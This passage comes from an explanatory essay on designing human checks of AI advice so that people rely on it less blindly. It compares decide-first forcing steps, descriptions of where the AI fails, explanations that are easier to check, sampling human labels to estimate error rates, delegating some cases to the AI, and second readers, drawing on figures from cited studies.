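This directly tests a lighter decide-first design. People skip the second look when they and the software agree, but they still have to make every first decision unaided. The software was so accurate that most disagreements were probably the person's mistake, so making people more willing to stand by their own answer was unlikely to help much.

The other two experiments let people request the AI's help. When people had asked for it, they followed a plain "match" or "mismatch" verdict more often but a similarity score less often. A request button could therefore reduce overreliance on one kind of advice and increase it on another.

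Designers can also add obstacles only on certain topics. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people answered questions on subjects such as biology and US foreign policy and could click to see a language model's answer. An obstacle appeared before the click only on topics where the person did better than the model. People who met the obstacle clicked less, and the time they spent generally didn't differ significantly. However, people who are good at a topic already have less reason to click, so the obstacle may not explain the whole difference in clicking.

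A quicker option is to tell people once where the AI tends to fail. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 people, who looked for fake reviews or classified satellite images or birds. Describing how the AI performed on particular groups of cases could raise accuracy, both by helping people spot its failures and by making them rely on it more where it was the better judge. A forcing step is meant to do only the first. The study had no forcing group, but a description would take much less time. A minute of reading spread over 100 decisions adds 0.6 seconds to each, compared with 30 seconds for the wait in the meal experiment. Somebody has to find out where the AI fails before writing the description.

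### Making each check cheaper

In the illustration of Lijo's search model, doubling the 3-minute check to 6 minutes raises the share of errors found from 45% to 70%. Halving the average time it takes to find an error achieves the same increase without lengthening the check. The designer does the work of speeding up the search once, while a longer check takes the user 3 more minutes on every draft.

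Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether making an AI's answers easier to check reduces overreliance in their first four studies, before using effort discounting in the fifth. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot tests. It explained its suggestion with a coloured line along its route, and the line passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

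| Study | People | What the researchers varied | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Size of maze, with or without the line | The line reduced it on the largest mazes, with no clear effect on smaller ones |
| 2 | 340, half of them from Study 1 | A line or written directions | Lower with the line |
| 3 | 286, all but 31 from Studies 1 and 2 | How obvious the explanation made an error | Lowest when the error was most obvious |
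| 4 | 114 | A bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower with the larger bonus |

An explanation helps only if it makes checking easier than doing the task. On a small maze, finding the exit takes little more work than following the line. On a maze of 50 by 50 squares, the line saves a lot of work, and an exploratory analysis found that it also made people more accurate. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help at any size, presumably because following dozens of them is hard work too.

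The paper reports these effects as model estimates, probably log-odds, instead of percentages. If so, the odds of accepting a wrong answer on the largest mazes were almost six times as high without the line (95% credible interval about 2.4 to 16). In the fourth study, the line cut those odds by a factor of about 12, and the larger bonus cut them by a factor of about 2.5. That bonus could add $4 over eight mazes, as much as the study's standard pay for 20 minutes. So a good explanation seems to have reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than a generous incentive to be careful did.

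In the third study, turning the line blue from the point where it crossed a wall reduced overreliance to zero, but only 15 people saw this version, with about three wrong suggestions each. Software that can recolour the line at the wall has also already detected that the answer is wrong, so it could withhold the answer instead. Some office tasks allow similar automatic checks, such as whether a column of figures adds up or a cited document exists. Where these checks are possible, nobody should be forced to spend time looking for those errors.

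None of the four studies included a forcing group, and they measured overreliance rather than time, so any comparison with forcing is an inference. The explanations also described the AI's route accurately, which real explanations often do not.

A 2025 study by de Jong and colleagues, with experiments on 264 and 210 people, gives a more direct comparison. They showed some people only part of the AI's solution, to make them think through the rest. According to the summary in *AI Watchdog*, partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more. This result doesn't count against every forcing step, because partial solutions withhold information that people could use for checking, and a question added alongside a complete explanation wouldn't.

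Many explanations don't make errors easier to find. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised how often people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, not a significant difference. The explanations seem to have made people more willing to agree with the AI without helping them tell when it was right.

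Links to evidence may help users more than an argument for the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites a question-answering study by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on wrong answers when the AI listed its sources. Readers can check an answer against a source, while a fluent explanation may only repeat the AI's mistake.

### Sampling to find the weak spots

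Someone who checks an AI's work can also use that time to learn how reliable the AI is on different kinds of task. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to divide a limited number of human answers, or labels, among many such tasks. In its main example, a firm wants the average response to each of 68 survey questions. An AI predicts the responses cheaply, and the firm uses real people's answers to correct the predictions.

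Some questions need more correction than others. Ye and colleagues define a question's difficulty as the variation in human answers that remains after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If the difficulties are known, the best number of labels for each question is proportional to

√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

In the survey, question difficulty ranged from 0.024 to 0.239. If every question matters equally and each label costs the same, the hardest question should get about three times as many labels as the easiest. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so the method estimates them as answers come in. It assigns each new label to the question where that label could reduce error most for its cost, allowing for how uncertain the estimate still is.

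In tests on synthetic data, the method matched the accuracy of spreading human labels evenly across questions while using up to 22.7% fewer labels. On the real survey, with more than 2,000 respondents, it saved at most 4.5%, probably because the questions didn't differ enough in difficulty to allow much more. By a rough calculation from the published spread in difficulty, even a perfect division of the labels would have saved less than 10%. Ye and colleagues found larger gains in constructed cases where importance and cost also varied.

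These savings apply only to estimates of averages over many answers. The method could help a company estimate how often its AI misreads invoices from each supplier, but it can't show whether a particular invoice was misread. It can reduce forced checks only indirectly, by showing where the AI's error rate is high enough to justify them. A manager who learns that nearly all the errors come from two suppliers can remove the forcing step for the others.

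### Letting the AI decide some cases

People could also use the time to handle more cases, as those who saw the AI's advice first did in the alien experiment. Letting the AI decide some cases alone would free even more time. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) explores this for content moderation, where there are too many posts for a person to decide each one with the AI's help.

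For example, a moderator might spend 40 seconds on each of 100 posts, or about 67 minutes in total. If the AI decides the 80 clearest posts alone, the moderator can spend the same time on the other 20, at 3 minutes 20 seconds each. If the AI is wrong on 1% of the 80, about one mistake gets through unseen. If it is wrong on 10%, eight mistakes get through, however carefully the moderator reviews the other 20.

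*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) develops rules for choosing which AI answers to release and which to send to an expert, while controlling the error rate among the released answers. Experts must first evaluate some of the AI's answers, and the paper derives a lower bound on the human effort this requires. Delegation therefore still requires checking, but experts can do it before the rules are put into use instead of checking every case.

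### A second judgement

A team could also spend the same time on a second opinion. In the search model, this has no advantage when one reader could find every error given enough time. One reader who looks for 6 minutes catches 70% of errors, and two readers who look for 3 minutes each catch the same share between them. The second reader helps only by noticing errors the first would never notice.

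Suppose each reader is blind to half of the errors, and these blind spots are unrelated. One reader then catches 35% of the errors in 6 minutes, while two readers with 3 minutes each catch 40%. But if each reader must first spend 2 of those minutes reading the draft, one reader catches 28% and two catch 17%. A second reader is therefore a better use of the time when the material is quick to take in, like a photograph, or when the first reader has large blind spots.

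Face matching fits the first description. Kokje and colleagues cite a study by Phillips and colleagues in which combining one trained face examiner's judgement with an algorithm's gave perfect accuracy. Combining the two statistically also avoids overreliance, since the examiner doesn't have to see the algorithm's answer. But the examiner still has to judge every case unaided, so compared with decide-first, this saves only the time spent comparing and revising.

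The second opinion can also come from another AI. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people made an initial guess at a question and could then switch to one of two AI answers. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with slightly more than a third for people alone and slightly more than half for a randomly chosen AI. Even an ideal choice of the better AI would have been right only about three-quarters of the time. Only 7.7% of final answers differed from both AI answers, so people mostly contributed by choosing well between the two. The researchers didn't compare this with forcing people to spend longer on a single AI answer.

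More opinions don't guarantee better decisions. Suppose three readers each judge five cases. All three get the first two right, but on each of the other three only one reader is right, a different one each time. Every reader is right on three of the five cases, but the majority is right on only two. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that majority voting, averaging probabilities and deferring to the most confident judge can each do worse than the least accurate judge. Whether combining judgments helps depends on who tends to be right when the others are wrong. The paper suggests that having one judge look only for the other's obvious errors can work, which is close to what a short check does.

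The benefit also depends on which result matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes clinicians who marked brief arousals in sleep recordings, some using an AI for quality control. Clinicians with AI typically didn't beat the AI alone at identifying individual arousals, but those who used an explainable AI for quality control often beat it on the counts that matter clinically. On average, clinicians took up less than half of the improvement the AI offered, with individuals ranging from 10% to 78%.

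None of these studies compared a forcing step with a second reader who took the same amount of time. Medical screening would be a good place to run that trial, because many programmes already pay for two readers. Two people could read each scan in one group, while in the other a single reader could decide, see the AI's findings and then revise. The total time per scan would be the same in both groups.

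### Why force every case anyway?

A forcing step applied only to flagged cases can miss errors that the AI makes with high confidence. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a yellow flag for uncertain predictions, but assumes that the AI's uncertainty estimates are accurate and that people know how to use the flag. The paper also notes that people struggle to interpret displays of uncertainty. A forcing step on every case avoids both problems and keeps working when a new version of the AI makes mistakes in unexpected places.

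However, a forced check can only catch errors that people are able to recognize. In the student experiment, a targeted check would have missed six of the AI's 16 mistakes because the AI was confident in those predictions. People without AI were right about those six students only 30% of the time, so even a perfect forcing step would probably have corrected only about two of the mistakes. Forcing can also fail outright. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs didn't reduce the AI's influence on psychiatric judgements of violence risk, especially among people who get less enjoyment from thinking.

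A sensible compromise is to require the forcing step for every flagged case and a random few of the others. If software flags 10 cases in 100 and the step also applies to one in 20 of the remaining 90, a 30-second step takes about 7 minutes in total instead of 50. The random checks would show whether the software is missing errors, but slowly. At 100 cases a day, collecting the 59 error-free checks that a 5% threshold requires would take about 13 working days.

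The other argument for making people decide first on every case is that they need practice. Someone who always decides first keeps doing the whole task, including the routine cases, and may be better prepared when the AI fails or is unavailable. Targeted checks would give a trainee only the cases that are hard for the AI, which seems a poor way to learn the basics. Hour-long experiments can't measure this benefit. A study would have to run for months and then test people without the AI.

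Even if practice has this value, forcing may not be the best way to provide it. A forcing step that adds 12 minutes to each working day takes 45 hours over a 225-day working year. An employer could spend those hours on training cases with known answers, where people find out immediately whether they were right. When people decide before seeing the AI's answer on live work, they find out only whether they agree with it.
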